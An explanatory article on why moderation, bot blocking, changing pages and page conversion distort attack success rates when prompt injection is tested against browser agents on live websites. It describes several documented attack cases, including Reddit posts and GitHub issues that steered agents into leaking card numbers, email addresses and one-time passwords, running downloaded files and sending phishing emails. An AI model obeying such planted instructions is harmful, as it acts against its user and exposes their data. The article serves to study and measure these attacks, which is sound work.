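# How Changing Pages, Content Moderation and Bot Blocking Distort Prompt Injection Tests on Live Websites

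## What has to happen before an injection on a live website can succeed?

A browser agent is an AI system that reads web pages and clicks, types and navigates to carry out a user's task. Perplexity's Comet and OpenAI's Atlas are browsers with an agent built in, and Anthropic's Claude in Chrome adds one to Google's browser. *BrowseSafe* (Zhang, Tenenholtz and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual design as an interface where the user types a request, a service that runs the AI model, and a browser that the service controls. Such an agent can act as well as answer questions. *Agentic Browser Security*, a post by Chaikin and Sahib for the browser company Brave, contrasts a request to summarise a page about London flights with an order to book one for next Friday.

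To do that work, the agent has to read pages that strangers wrote. The model receives the user's request and the page together as one text, and *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) points out that these systems have no reliable way to separate instructions from other content. Indirect prompt injection (injection for short) exploits this weakness. An attacker places instructions in content that an agent will read, intending to make it act against its user's wishes. NIST, the US standards agency, also uses the name agent hijacking, and lists the theft of a user's sensitive data as a possible result. Brave's researchers found the flaw in Comet. As the software developer Willison explained, when a user asked for a summary of a page, Comet passed part of that page to its model without separating it from the user's instructions, so a command in a Reddit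 post could also reach the model.

Researchers measure the danger by the attack success rate (ASR), the share of test runs in which the attacker achieves their goal. Interpreting this rate requires knowing which runs were counted. Many studies use a replica, a copy or imitation of a website that the researchers host and can reset. For example, *WASP* (Evtimov, Zharmagambetov et al., 2025) uses clones of Reddit and the programming site GitLab. In a live test, the agent visits real websites on the public internet. This is closer to what users face, but the researchers don't control the page. The site's owners, moderators, other visitors or security software can end the experiment without the researchers noticing.

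### A shopping request, step by step

Suppose a user asks a browser agent where to buy Air Jordan shoes in size 10. The agent searches Google, finds a Reddit thread that looks relevant, and reads a post with instructions to finish the purchase on another website. An attacker runs that site, which has a form for the card number that the user gave the agent. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) built attacks like this in *Commercial LLM Agents Are Already Vulnerable to Simple Yet Dangerous Attacks*. For the card theft, they invented a luxury refrigerator so that real shoppers would be unlikely to find their posts.

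Before the card number can reach the attacker, eight things have to happen:

1. Someone posts the hostile text on the forum.
2. The post stays up until the agent arrives.
3. The site includes the post in the page it serves to this visitor.
4. The agent gets through the site's access checks.
5. The agent navigates to that page.
6. The text enters the agent's input.
7. The agent follows the instruction.
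8. The agent completes the harmful action.

Exposure is the moment when the injected text enters the agent's input during a run. Everything before exposure determines only whether a test takes place.

### Getting the text onto the page and keeping it there

On a real forum, an attacker needs permission to post and can write only where the site lets visitors write. A filter may also reject the text at once. *RedTeamCUA* (Liao, Jones and colleagues, 2025) limits its attacker to comments, chat messages and shared files, but its software writes the injection straight into the replica's database, which removes any uncertainty about whether the site will accept it. Injections can also reach a page without a forum post. Khodayari and colleagues searched the public web and found that most injections had been placed by site operators, who need nobody's permission, and that few were in user comments.

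A replica can still fail at this first step if its software is faulty. Shaw (2026), in *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation*, audited a benchmark that inserted the attack text only when a description field matched one of four fixed phrases. The field did not match for 39 of the 43 attacks. The program gave no warning, so the agent ran in an environment without the intended attack, and each of these runs still counted as an attack trial.

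Once the text is posted, it can still be moderated, meaning that a platform's staff, volunteers or automatic filters remove, hide or down-rank it. To avoid this, Li and colleagues wrote Reddit posts that sent the agent to a site of their own, and put the more harmful instructions there so that Reddit could not detect them and ban the posts. Moderation practices can also change. After press coverage of *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, 2026), a Reddit community about medical supplements realised that it was a target and revised its practices. A replica of a site has no moderators unless the researchers build some in, and resetting it restores any post that was removed.

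Web drift, which is change over time in pages, site features, search results or access rules, can make a test go stale even if nobody deletes anything. On a busy forum, newer replies may do this by pushing the post onto a second page. Researchers can guard against some of this drift with a presence check, a separate page load around the time of the run that confirms the text is still there.

Even so, the check shows only what the site sent to one particular browser. Some sites use cloaking, which means serving different content to different kinds of visitor, such as AI agents and people. Khodayari and colleagues mention defences that use cloaking to hide content from agents, and describe them as recent and not yet widely used. A logged-in account or a different sort order can also change what a visitor sees, without being meant as a defence. A replica serves every visitor the same page unless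 someone programs it otherwise.

### Getting the agent to the text

Bot blocking is any measure that refuses, delays or challenges visitors that a site classifies as automated. One such challenge is a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to be easy for people and hard for programs. *Emergence WebVoyager* (2026), a study of how to test web agents consistently, lists Amazon and Cambridge Dictionary among the sites that now intermittently show CAPTCHAs or deny access. Agents respond to these barriers differently. In one run from *ClawBench* (2026), a benchmark of everyday online tasks, an agent told to find an apartment on the property site Zillow met a verification page at every entry point, gave up, and switched to a rival site that had no such barrier. If the hostile text had been in a Zillow listing, the agent would never have seen it.

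Some agents refuse to bypass checks meant to block bots. In tests for *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (2026), Anthropic's Chrome agent declined to solve one brand of CAPTCHA in 20 separate attempts, and agents running on Claude models sometimes cited rules against circumventing human-verification systems. An agent that stops at these checks will read fewer injections on protected sites than one that gets past them, regardless of how either would respond to an injection. Replicas usually have no bot filter, but they may have login pages. In *WASP*, the Claude agents had to sign in themselves before starting on the user's request.

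The user's employer can also keep the agent from reaching the injection. *IPI-proxy* (Chen, Toyoda and colleagues, 2026) notes that many companies confine their agents to a list of approved domains. Such an agent cannot open a benchmark's attack page at an unapproved address, whether the page is on a live site or a replica.

Then the agent has to find the right page. On the live web, our shopper depends on a search engine whose results change, so it may pick a different thread or none. A replica only partly solves this problem, because a weak agent can get lost there too. Liao and colleagues found that GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, often failed to reach the page with the injection. They couldn't tell from those failures how the model would behave once it got there, so they added a setting that places the agent directly at the injected text. *WASP* also sends its agents straight to the page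 with the injection.

Even after an agent opens the page, the injection may not reach the model. The agent's software first converts the page into a form the model can read: HTML code, simplified text, a screenshot, or an accessibility tree, which is the outline of a page's elements that browsers build for screen readers. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) warn in *BrowseSafe++* that this conversion can remove or alter an injection, so they check that each one appears in all four forms. If it does not, they move it elsewhere on the page, and they discard the case after three failed attempts. Most of the injections that Khodayari and colleagues found are in parts of the code that a browser never displays, so an agent working from screenshots would miss them.

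The injection also has to be in the part of the page that the agent receives. In *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents*, Saban (2026) gave the agents an accessibility tree limited to 4,000 characters, so an injection near the end of a long page might have been cut off. This could have explained why attacks on the newest models kept failing, but Saban ruled it out because attacks still failed when the hostile text was at the top of the page. Replicas of websites are equally affected, because the agent's software makes the cut.

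### Following the instruction and finishing the job

Once the hostile post is in its input, the shopping agent either follows the post's instructions or continues shopping. Training affects which it does. Anthropic, for example, trains its models on injections in simulated web pages and rewards them for refusing. Testers can measure this step on a live site or a replica, with far less interference on the replica.

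An agent that follows an injected instruction may still fail to complete the attack. Evtimov and colleagues tracked each action of hijacked GPT-4o agents and found that some returned to the user's task halfway through, while others clicked on unrelated parts of the page even though their written reasoning was aimed at the attacker's goal. They call this "security through incompetence", but it is weak protection because a more capable model would finish the attack. Products can also include safeguards. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* describes a check that blocks an action when it does not match the user's request. On the live web, the attacker's site may also be offline by the time the agent gets there. Replicas can contain accidental obstacles too. In one of Saban's experiments, login walls in the test software stopped most of the agents that had started to exfiltrate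 data.

### Resisting an attack and never meeting it

An agent that reads the hostile post, ignores it and buys the shoes from an ordinary shop has resisted the injection. If the agent meets a CAPTCHA on the way to Reddit and tries another site instead, the card number is just as safe, but the run gives no evidence about the agent's resistance. An agent that opens the attacker's form but can't work out how to fill it in has seen the injection and been hijacked by it, even though it failed to finish the attacker's task.

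Most scoring methods label all these runs "attack failed" because they check only whether the attacker's goal was achieved. *WASP* bases its main score on a rule that checks the website's final state, such as whether the project still exists or the email address has changed. A second score, from an AI judge that reads the agent's steps, identifies agents that were hijacked but did not finish the attack. *IPI-proxy* has a server that records each time an agent sends data to the attacker's address. If there is no record, the agent may have refused, crashed, or never loaded the page.

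Some studies record how far an injection got but combine different outcomes when they report results. *Security Assessment of DeepSeek Harness with A.I.G* (Ying, Wu and colleagues, 2026) records whether the hostile content in each run reached the model, whether the model's plan changed, whether a sensitive action followed and whether the details of that action matched the attacker's aim. Its main results group explicit refusals with runs where the hostile content reached the model without visible effect, under the label "Failure / not reached", although the paper's text reports the two separately.

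The habit of scoring by outcome comes from ordinary tests of ability. The judge in *BrowserForge* (2026), a system for training and testing web agents, counts an access block as the agent's failure even though the agent didn't cause it. A blocked visit therefore makes an agent look worse in a test of ability but safer in a security test.

According to Shaw, a test is a valid measurement only if the attack text can reach the agent, the user's task is possible, and the success condition is triggered by the attacker's action and not by anything legitimate. After repairing the faulty benchmark to meet these conditions, Shaw found an open model that reached the hostile content in 41 of 43 attacks and did not follow it in any of them. Because the model's exposure was recorded, this is evidence that it resists at least those particular texts. A conditional ASR counts only the runs in which the agent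 was exposed to the attack text.

Such records matter more as successes become rare. Anthropic reports that in one of its evaluations no attack succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5, even without the product's additional filters. When every attack fails, readers can't tell from the outcomes alone whether the model resisted the attacks or the experiment was broken. Weak tests can also make an agent look more vulnerable than it is. In Saban's tests, one GPT-4o agent kept clicking the same spot and could not complete its tasks under any conditions, so an attack telling it to stop work was wrongly credited with stopping it.

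### When a loss protects users and when it misleads researchers

Real-world risk is how likely an attack is to harm users, given everything that stands between the attacker and the model. Model susceptibility is the narrower question of how readily the agent follows a hostile instruction once it has read it. If a moderator deletes a hostile post within an hour, shoppers who send their agents to that thread afterwards are safer. A study of the real-world risk to shoppers should therefore count runs made after the deletion.

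In a study of susceptibility, the deletion is a confound because it changes the result and can be mistaken for a difference between models. If a researcher tests one model on Monday and another on Tuesday, and the post disappears overnight, the second model will look more resistant. An agent that trips bot filters more often than a rival company's agent will also look more resistant. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov avoid this problem in their work on research agents by recording separately whether the search returned the altered page, whether the agent's report cited it, and whether the report named the product that the attacker wanted to promote.

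Even as a measure of risk, a run lost because a forum removed the post should be interpreted carefully. The forum provides the protection, so the agent loses it on sites with laxer rules. The protection also depends on how hard the attacker tries. Li and colleagues observe that a determined attacker could fill popular forums with hostile posts, which the researchers declined to do for the sake of the forums' users. We therefore can't infer much from the removal of one researcher's post about how well a forum would stop hundreds.

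The product itself can stop an injection before it tests the model. Anthropic scans untrusted content as it enters the model's context. If such a scan leads the product to discard a hostile post before the model acts on it, a customer choosing a browser agent can fairly say that the agent resisted the attack, but a researcher studying the model would have to record that the model never faced it.

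## What did researchers find when they planted injections on real sites?

In February 2025, Li and colleagues at Columbia University and the University of Maryland published an early live test of commercial browser agents. They wrote the Reddit posts used in the shopping example and tested them on two products. Anthropic's Computer Use operated a Linux computer, while MultiOn, a start-up's agent, worked through an extension in the user's own Chrome browser.

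### The refrigerator that did not exist

The product in the card-theft attack was an "AI-Enhanced German Refrigerator", the Himmelblau Königskühl Diplomat DK-75. Li and colleagues built it a website with specifications, a privacy notice and a form that asked for a credit card number in return for technical documents. They registered a domain, had Google index it, and wrote Reddit posts that linked to it. Some posts told the agent to finish the user's request on the linked site. Others imitated advertising, with pictures, in a subreddit the researchers had set up. The researchers did not save anything the agents typed into the form.

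Computer Use leaked private data, such as the card number and address, in 10 out of 10 trials when it reached the site from a Reddit post, but in 0 out of 10 when the researchers gave it the site's URL directly.

Two more attacks worked the same way. In one, the post and the linked site told the agent to download and run a VPN program. Li and colleagues deliberately made this site look suspicious, but Computer Use still ran the file in all 10 trials. In the other, the agent emailed the user's mother from the user's Gmail account to ask for money or card details. It sent the email in all 10 trials, five for each of two versions. The researchers also varied the posts and found that the plainest ones worked best, but they don't report rates for the variants.

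### What ten out of ten leaves out

The successful trials began with the agent already on the Reddit post. Li and colleagues also tested the whole route from the user's request, to check that it worked, but published no success rate for it. Their 10 out of 10 is therefore close to a conditional ASR. A shopper's risk also depends on how often the agent's search leads it to the post. If one refrigerator search in five had done so, the same agent would have given up the card in at most 20% of requests, even though it was no harder to hijack.

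The invented product also made the researchers' pages easier to find. No real shop or review competes for the name Himmelblau Königskühl, so an agent that searches for it will find little else. The invented name protected real shoppers, but we can't use the experiment to estimate how often an agent looking for Air Jordans would land on a hostile post. *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning* (2026) describes a televised consumer investigation from March 2026 that invented a fitness tracker called Apollo-9 and posted many fake reviews of it online. Several chatbots then ranked it among their top choices. This name had no competing pages either, but the investigation was not an injection test, because the reviews contained false claims and no instructions.

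Li and colleagues do not report how many of their posts Reddit removed, how long the posts stayed up, or how often a site challenged the agent as a bot. Such losses would not have lowered the success rate, because the trials started at the post. A post deleted by a moderator would have dropped out of the experiment without being counted as a failure.

Ten trials is also a small sample. An agent that falls for a post 80% of the time will fall for it ten times in a row about 11% of the time. All ten trials in the card test used the same post, so they show how reliably one text worked on one agent but provide little evidence about other texts.

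The gap between 10 and 0 is far too large to be chance, but its cause is less certain. Li and colleagues attribute it to the trust that agents place in established platforms. However, agents that came through Reddit had also read a post telling them to complete the user's request on the other site, while agents that received the bare address had not. That instruction may explain the whole gap, with Reddit's reputation adding nothing. Putting the same post on an unknown website would have separated the two explanations.

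The second target, MultiOn, was disabled during the study, when its maker reorganised as a consumer AI company called Please. Li and colleagues had already carried out several successful attacks on it and considered it extremely vulnerable, but they had not yet started recording success rates. The published evidence on MultiOn is therefore informal, such as the observation that it reliably downloaded and opened an untrustworthy PDF. The paper's introduction lists MultiOn among the agents that sent phishing emails, but according to the section on that attack, the service was already offline, and the results there cover only Computer Use. Losing MultiOn also made the email test less realistic. MultiOn would have found the user's Gmail account open in the browser, whereas Computer Use could not start from a logged-in browser, so the researchers assumed the user had put the password in its instructions.

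### Demonstrations on GitHub and Reddit

Other tests on platforms that the testers did not own have come mainly from security researchers who wanted to prove that a product had a flaw. Embrace The Red's *ChatGPT Operator*, which Willison linked to on 17 February 2025, describes one by Johann Rehberger. He put the injection in an issue on the code-sharing site GitHub, because strangers can open issues on most projects there. He then gave OpenAI's browser agent, Operator, the issue's address or asked it to investigate the issue. Operator followed a link in the issue to Rehberger's own page, opened the user's account settings on the forum Hacker News, copied the private email address and typed it into Rehberger's page, which sent him every keystroke. Versions of the attack also worked with accounts on Booking.com and The Guardian.

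Rehberger reports that the attack worked inconsistently, but he doesn't say how many times he ran it. In an early test, Operator followed a hostile instruction to change his GitHub status without asking for confirmation, but he could not reproduce this. One success shows that the safeguard can fail, but calculating an attack success rate would require knowing how many times he tried and whether Operator reached the GitHub issue each time.

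In August 2025, Chaikin and Sahib of Brave demonstrated an attack on Comet using instructions hidden in a Reddit comment. They put the instructions behind a spoiler tag, which covers text until a reader clicks on it. When a user who already had the page open pressed the summary button, Comet looked up the user's email address in their Perplexity account, requested a one-time password, read it in the user's Gmail, and posted the address and password in a reply to the comment. Reddit could have interrupted the attack by removing the comment before the user arrived or by rejecting the reply that carried the stolen data. Chaikin and Sahib don't mention any removals or say how many times they tried the attack.

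The Hacker News (2026) reported a similar case in which Orca Security hid instructions in a GitHub issue and gained control of Copilot, the coding agent in GitHub's online programming environment. That agent processes the issue automatically, so it can't make search or navigation errors.

### Commercial agents on the researchers' own pages

In most live tests, researchers put up their own website instead of using other people's platforms, write the injection into it and send a commercial agent there. This removes most of the obstacles between the attacker and the model. Nobody rejects or deletes the text, no bot filter blocks the agent unless the researchers install one, and the agent is usually given the address, so it doesn't have to find the site. Of the eight steps from hostile post to stolen card number, only the last three remain, starting with exposure. The agent is still the real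 product, with whatever filters and confirmation requests its maker has added.

In *Mind the Web*, Shapira, Gandhi and colleagues (2025) built a travel site called City-Explorer and posted their injections as visitor comments. They disguised the injections as helpful notes, for example that the page was out of date and a better version was available elsewhere. They then asked four agents (OpenAI's Operator, Browser Use, Do Browser and OpenOperator) to do ordinary tasks, such as summarising the page. One agent joined a video call with the user's camera switched on, and another sent a file from the user's computer to the attacker.

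The success rates come from Browser Use, an agent that can run on different AI models. In 20 trials for each combination of attack and model, attacks that stalled the agent or sent it to a phishing page succeeded 90–100% of the time. Attacks that stole files or posted on social media succeeded 80–100% of the time. For the harder attacks, Shapira and colleagues sometimes reworded the comment to suit a model, so an attacker's first attempt might succeed less often. The user's wording also mattered. When the user said they were going for coffee and wanted the task handled "end-to-end", Operator posted an embarrassing comment without asking for confirmation. Getting it to do this was much harder without that phrase.

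Even with City-Explorer, the experiment still relied partly on the live web, because some of the harmful actions took place on Twitter, Facebook and Google Meet, where the researchers used test accounts. If Twitter had challenged a hijacked agent when it tried to post, the post would have failed, and the agent could have been mistaken for one that resisted the injection.

In *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026) of the University of Washington tested seven browsers in January and February 2026. They wanted to know whether agents break the same-origin policy, which stops one website from reading another's content in the same browser. They set up test pages on two domains, and each part of a page named a different animal that a fictional Alice likes. They then asked the agent which animals Alice liked, and its answer showed which parts it had read.

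An injection can fail to reach the agent even on a page that the researchers fully control. Text in an embedded frame (a page within the page, often used for advertisements) reached Claude for Chrome, Comet, Gemini in Chrome and ChatGPT Atlas in Agent Mode. It did not reach Brave's Leo, Copilot in Edge, Firefox's AI mode or Atlas without Agent Mode. An injection in an advertisement loaded this way would therefore fail against the second group, even if their models would have obeyed it.

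In the injection test, a page told the agent to type "hello" into one field and "goodbye" into a password field, and the user asked the agent to do whatever the page specified. Atlas complied in Agent Mode, but asked for permission first when Agent Mode was off. Claude for Chrome, Comet and Gemini declined, and the remaining three did not type into pages even when the user asked them to. The test was easy to fail because the user had asked the agent to obey the page. Roesner and Kohlbrenner did not try more sophisticated attacks. They recorded a "yes" after a single success and a "no" only after at least three further attempts in fresh conversations, so their results don't measure how often the injection succeeds. They also caution that they couldn't always tell whether a browser was unable to do something or its model was refusing.

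In *Voluntary Servitude*, Zendel, Levy and colleagues (2026) measured how often two attacks succeeded. They served a page of customer reviews from their own domain and asked four agents for a recommendation, 20 times for each attack. One attack was a conventional injection that told the agent which company to choose. The other was a fake review that accused the competing companies of a safety hazard and gave the agent no instructions. The conventional injection succeeded in 20% of trials with Copilot in Edge, 100% with Brave's assistant, and none with Comet or OpenAI's Codex browser. The fake review succeeded in 100% of trials with both Copilot and Brave's assistant, 60% with Comet, and 20% with the Codex browser.

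Comet chose the attacker's company in 12 of 20 trials when the planted text was a fake review, which isn't strictly an injection, so reviews on such a page evidently reach its model. Its result of 0 out of 20 for planted instructions therefore probably reflects a real defence rather than a failure to receive the text. That defence may not be the model's own, because a filter in the product could have caught the instructions first. In a separate part of the study, two widely used detectors flagged 46% and 84% of the conventional injections, but at most 22% of the fake safety reviews.

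Security companies have also tested agents on their own pages, usually without counting runs. Guardio's *Scamlexity*, which The Hacker News (2025) covered in August, describes a test in which Guardio asked Comet to buy an Apple Watch from a fake Walmart shop. Over several runs, Comet sometimes refused, sometimes handed the checkout back to the user, and sometimes paid. Another Guardio page showed a fake CAPTCHA with hidden text telling the agent that it could solve the CAPTCHA itself by clicking a button, which downloaded a harmless file. Guardio also led Comet to a real phishing page imitating the bank Wells Fargo, which criminals had been running for several days. That page was built to fool people and contained no instructions for agents.

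In October 2025, Chaikin and Sahib reported in *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots* that the Comet browser obeyed faint text they had hidden in an image when a user took a screenshot and asked about the page. Another browser, Fellou, followed visible instructions on a page as soon as the user asked it to go there.

### Letting the agent search for the page

Two tests on the researchers' own pages restored the search step. Tenable's *HackedGPT*, from November 2025, describes a website with humorous information about the researchers' own team, under the name LLM Ninjas. When the researchers asked ChatGPT about the group, it found the site through its own search and followed the injection there. ChatGPT was answering questions in this test, not operating a browser for the user, and the niche name helped in the same way as the invented refrigerator. Tenable also noticed that ChatGPT answered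 from a stored copy of a page it had already opened instead of reloading it. Repeating such a test may therefore produce another answer without ChatGPT visiting the page again.

*The Long Con on the Web* (2026) measures how often an agent finds and uses planted pages through web search. It studies a fraud in which a website gives coding agents correct technical help several times before asking for something harmful. The researchers ran the fraud itself only on a closed local network. For the public web, they wrote harmless help pages for all 56 of their scenarios, put them on public domains, and let one agent look for help through Bing. The agent retrieved the intended page in 46 scenarios and used its advice in 43. In the other three, it rejected the page because it was wary of outside instructions for an internal company task. In the remaining ten scenarios, it never retrieved the page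 because public pages with similar titles ranked higher.

If the pages had been hostile and the researchers had recorded only whether the fraud succeeded, those ten scenarios would have looked the same as the three in which the agent was cautious. The paper's conclusion that the attack remains effective on the public web goes further than the evidence. The public test shows that an agent can find such pages and will often follow their advice, but no agent encountered the harmful request there.

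### Who counted the losses

The table lists the live tests of browser agents, together with the two search-based tests of ChatGPT and a coding agent.

| Test | Where the planted text was | Number of runs | Starting point | Removals counted? | Blocks counted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Reddit, linking to their own site | 10 for each attack | The Reddit post; the malicious site in the comparison | No | No |
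| Embrace The Red | GitHub issue | Not given | Address of the issue | No | No |
| Chaikin and Sahib, August 2025 | Reddit comment | Not given | Page already open | No | No |
| Shapira and colleagues | Own travel site | 20 for each attack and model | Own page | No | No |
| Guardio | Own pages, plus a real phishing page | "Multiple times" | Open page, or a link in a message | No | No |
| Chaikin and Sahib, October 2025 | Own pages | Not given | Screenshot of the page, or a request to open it | No | No |
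| Tenable | Own blogs and websites | Not given | Request to summarise the blog, or a plain question | No | No |
| Roesner and Kohlbrenner | Own pages on two domains | At least 3 repeats after a failure | Page already open | No | No |
| Zendel and colleagues | Own review page | 20 for each attack and agent | Own page | No | No |
| *The Long Con on the Web* | Own public domains (harmless pages) | 56 scenarios | Bing search | No | Not separately; 10 pages not retrieved |

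None of the ten studies reports how many planted texts a platform removed or how many runs a bot check stopped. This matters less for the seven that used the researchers' own pages, because those pages had no moderator and the researchers controlled access to them. It matters most for the three on Reddit and GitHub, two of which also don't give the number of attempts.

The gap comes partly from the tests' purpose. Someone reporting a flaw to a company needs one convincing success, and failed attempts add nothing to the report. OpenAI declined Roesner and Kohlbrenner's report because it did not contain a complete working attack. Researchers also run few tests on public platforms for ethical reasons. *One Polluted Page Is Enough* (2026) altered saved copies of web pages because fake brands on the live web could harm real users. *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (2026) used a simulated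 search service, and Zhang and colleagues intercepted what their agents retrieved instead of posting on Reddit.

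## How long does injected text stay on a page?

None of the live tests on Reddit or GitHub counted removals, so we have to estimate how long an injection lasts from other evidence. The best comes from studies of how Reddit moderates ordinary posts and a survey of injections already on the public web.

### How a post disappears

Moderation software can remove a post before anyone reads it. Many subreddits, Reddit's communities, use AutoModerator, a program that checks new posts against rules written by volunteer moderators. *Bottom-up systems at scale* (2024) found that the average subreddit had almost no removed comments from 2011 to 2014. The figure jumped to 197 in 2015, when AutoModerator arrived, and ranged from 606 to 845 over the next five years. The total number of comments did not jump, so the study attributes the increase in removals to the new tools rather than to a sudden rise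 in bad behaviour.

Many removals have more to do with the account than with the text. *Who, Why, and How* (2026) sorted removed Reddit posts by the reason given. The most common reason was too little karma, the score that users earn from other people's votes, with 87,123 posts. Another 37,972 posts came from unverified accounts and 24,266 from new ones. These three reasons make up about 62% of the removals listed, and spam makes up less than 6%. A researcher who opens an account for an experiment could therefore lose a post whatever it said. An attacker with an established account would not face these removals, so the test would exaggerate how well the forum protects its readers.

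Volunteer moderators and Reddit's staff also remove posts that pass the filters. *Throwaway Accounts and Moderation on Reddit* (2025) collected public moderation logs containing 12,336 removals of posts and comments, plus 2,542 cases that moderators marked as spam. The logs also contain 8,912 approvals. Moderators can release a post that a filter held back by approving it, so missing text sometimes returns. An injection could be present when testers check on Monday and Friday but absent on Wednesday.

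Bans make it harder to replace a lost post. In r/changemyview, a debating subreddit, a third removal within six months triggers a temporary ban, according to *Content Removal as a Moderation Strategy* (2019). A researcher who kept reposting a deleted injection there would soon lose the use of the account. Reddit's staff can also ban whole subreddits, and they banned 430,544 in the first half of 2025, mostly for spam, according to the copyright news site TorrentFreak. A ban on the subreddit that Li and colleagues set up would have removed all its refrigerator advertisements at once.

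Other users can bury injected text without removing it. Reddit's *AB 587 Terms of Service Report*, filed with the state of California, describes voting as part of the site's approach to moderation. Downvotes can push a comment towards the bottom of a thread. A presence check that searches the whole page will still find the comment, but an agent that receives only the first few thousand characters will not.

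Researchers may also delete their own posts to protect real users. If a run crashes and they repeat it after deleting the posts, the agent will not find the injected text.

Even when a post survives, its age may not show how long the hostile text has been there. *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search*, an article from the technology news site 404 Media, describes a thread on r/biohackers, a subreddit about supplements and experimental drugs. The thread appeared to come from an ordinary person worried about their cholesterol. After it attracted comments, its author edited the first post to add a link to an app. A moderator, who believes the app's makers wrote the post, eventually deleted it. Measuring from the date of the post would have overestimated how long the link was up.

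### Why the author's own view is unreliable

When a Reddit moderator removes a comment, the public sees "[removed]" in place of the text. The moderators and the logged-in author can generally still read the original. Some platforms also hide everything an account posts from everyone except its owner, without telling the owner. This practice, known as shadow banning, is meant to keep spammers posting where no one else can see them instead of opening new accounts.

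If a site hides a planted post from everyone except its author, a researcher who checks it from the account that posted it will see nothing wrong, while an agent using another account or none won't find it. The researcher may then wrongly conclude that the agent resisted the injection. The opposite error can occur when the agent uses the author's logged-in browser, because it may obey a post that no real user could have seen.

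*Hybrid Approaches to Detect Comments Violating Macro Norms on Reddit* (2019) identified removed comments without relying on what the commenter could see. Its researchers copied comments as they appeared on Reddit, requested them again 24 hours later, and looked for "[removed]" in place of the text. Over ten months they collected 4,605,947 comments that moderators had removed.

### Injections that were already on the web

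Khodayari and colleagues found most of their injections in an October 2025 crawl of the public web. In January 2026, they opened the pages that had injections in their HTML to see whether a human visitor would notice the text. Of 4,608 injections, 1,583 (about 34%) were gone, and another 86 were on pages that would not load. If injections kept disappearing at the same rate, 34% every three months, half would be gone after about five months.

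However, the 34% may include injections that still existed. Some listings had expired and some forms had changed, but a site may also have shown the automated browser a different page. The researchers reloaded the pages in an ordinary browser window and checked them by hand, which makes a different page less likely. But a site can also recognise visitors in other ways, such as by their network address.

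The losses were also concentrated, with the 1,583 missing injections coming from only 95 hosts (roughly, websites), an average of about 17 each. A single redesign could have removed many of them, so we shouldn't treat them as 1,583 separate decisions to delete text.

To find out how long injections had been in place, Khodayari and colleagues also searched the Internet Archive, which stores old copies of web pages, for earlier versions of 9,676 pages that contained an injection in October 2025.

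| Time before October 2025 | Pages with an archived copy | Copies that already held an injection |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 9,236 | 8,600 (93.1%) |
| 6 months | 8,896 | 6,877 (77.3%) |
| 12 months | 8,620 | 5,672 (65.8%) |

The researchers started with pages that still had an injection in October 2025, so their sample excludes any injection deleted before then. The last row therefore doesn't show that about two-thirds of injections survive for a year.

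An invented example shows how large this error can be. Suppose ten injections stay on the web permanently, and every day someone posts another, which a moderator deletes after 24 hours. A crawl on any given day finds 11 injections, and ten of them, or 91%, were already there a year earlier. But 375 injections existed during that year, and 365 of them lasted only a day. To measure survival, researchers would have to start with every injection present in October 2024 and count how many were still there a year later.

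Missing archive copies push the percentages up a little more, because the pages without a copy were mainly new or short-lived. If none of those pages had held an injection a year earlier, the 12-month figure would fall from 65.8% to about 59%.

These figures also come mainly from sites where nobody moderates the text. Site operators placed 80.6% of the injections in the crawl, more than half of them in HTTP headers, the information a server sends before a page. Ordinary visitors don't see headers, so they won't report the injected text, and it stays until the operator changes the server's settings. Another 17.6% were in material such as job advertisements and marketplace listings. Only 220 injections, or 1.8%, came from users' comments and similar contributions.

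Moderation may help explain why only 1.8% were found there. A crawler is unlikely to visit a page during the hour before a moderator deletes a hostile comment, and the crawl also under-represents social media. The figure is therefore weak evidence of how often people try to plant injections on forums, or how long those injections last.

### What platforms remove, and how quickly

The platforms' own figures are more relevant for posts on moderated sites. TorrentFreak reports that Reddit's moderators and staff removed more than 158 million pieces of content in the first half of 2025, while users added over 2 billion. Removals were therefore roughly 8% of the amount added, or about 870,000 a day. On Facebook and Instagram, the share removed was below 1% in the third quarter of 2025, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025).

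Meta counted only content that broke its own policies, while Reddit's total includes removals by volunteers enforcing local rules, so the difference doesn't mean that an injection is eight times as likely to disappear from Reddit. *Who, Why, and How*, for example, found that more posts were removed for being in the wrong format than for being spam.

To judge how much time they have to run a test, researchers need to know how quickly moderators remove comments, as well as how many they remove. *Hybrid Approaches to Detect Comments Violating Macro Norms on Reddit* cites earlier work showing that moderators catch most rule-breaking comments within 24 hours. *Multilingual Content Moderation* (2023) found that removals were most frequent in the first three days. The study checked 452,000 comments a week after posting and again more than two months after posting. The first check had already caught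 92.89% of the removals visible at the second, so about one removal in 14 came after the first week.

Reddit has since become faster at some kinds of removal. MediaPost's *Reddit Infiltrated By AI Stealth Marketing In Brand Citation Race* (2026) reports that new AI tools cut the time taken to act on hateful or violent content from hours to under five seconds. According to Reddit figures reported by Global Dating Insights, a trade publication, the company's improved spam detectors block about 25,000 posts and comments a day, and most of the spam activity they detect never reaches users. But people still see spam more than 23 million times a day, so plenty of it stays up long enough for someone to read it.

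Response times can also omit part of the time a post spends online. Jodel, a local community app, took an average of 31 minutes to resolve reports of discrimination and violence in Saudi Arabia (Jodel, 2026). That average excludes automatic removals and any time a post was online before someone reported it. A post that nobody reports may stay up indefinitely.

### Would an injection last as long as an ordinary post?

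An injection could disappear much faster than the average Reddit post. Li and colleagues' refrigerator posts looked like advertising and sent readers to an unknown shop, the kind of content spam filters are designed to catch. Reddit has also begun using AI against AI-written marketing (Bloomberg, *Reddit Is Cracking Down on AI Marketing Slop With Its Own AI*, 2026).

On the other hand, few people would have come across a post about an invented refrigerator, and fewer still would have reported it. Removal times from busy forums could therefore greatly underestimate how long such a post stays up. The same hostile text in a popular thread about Air Jordans would have many more readers who might report it.

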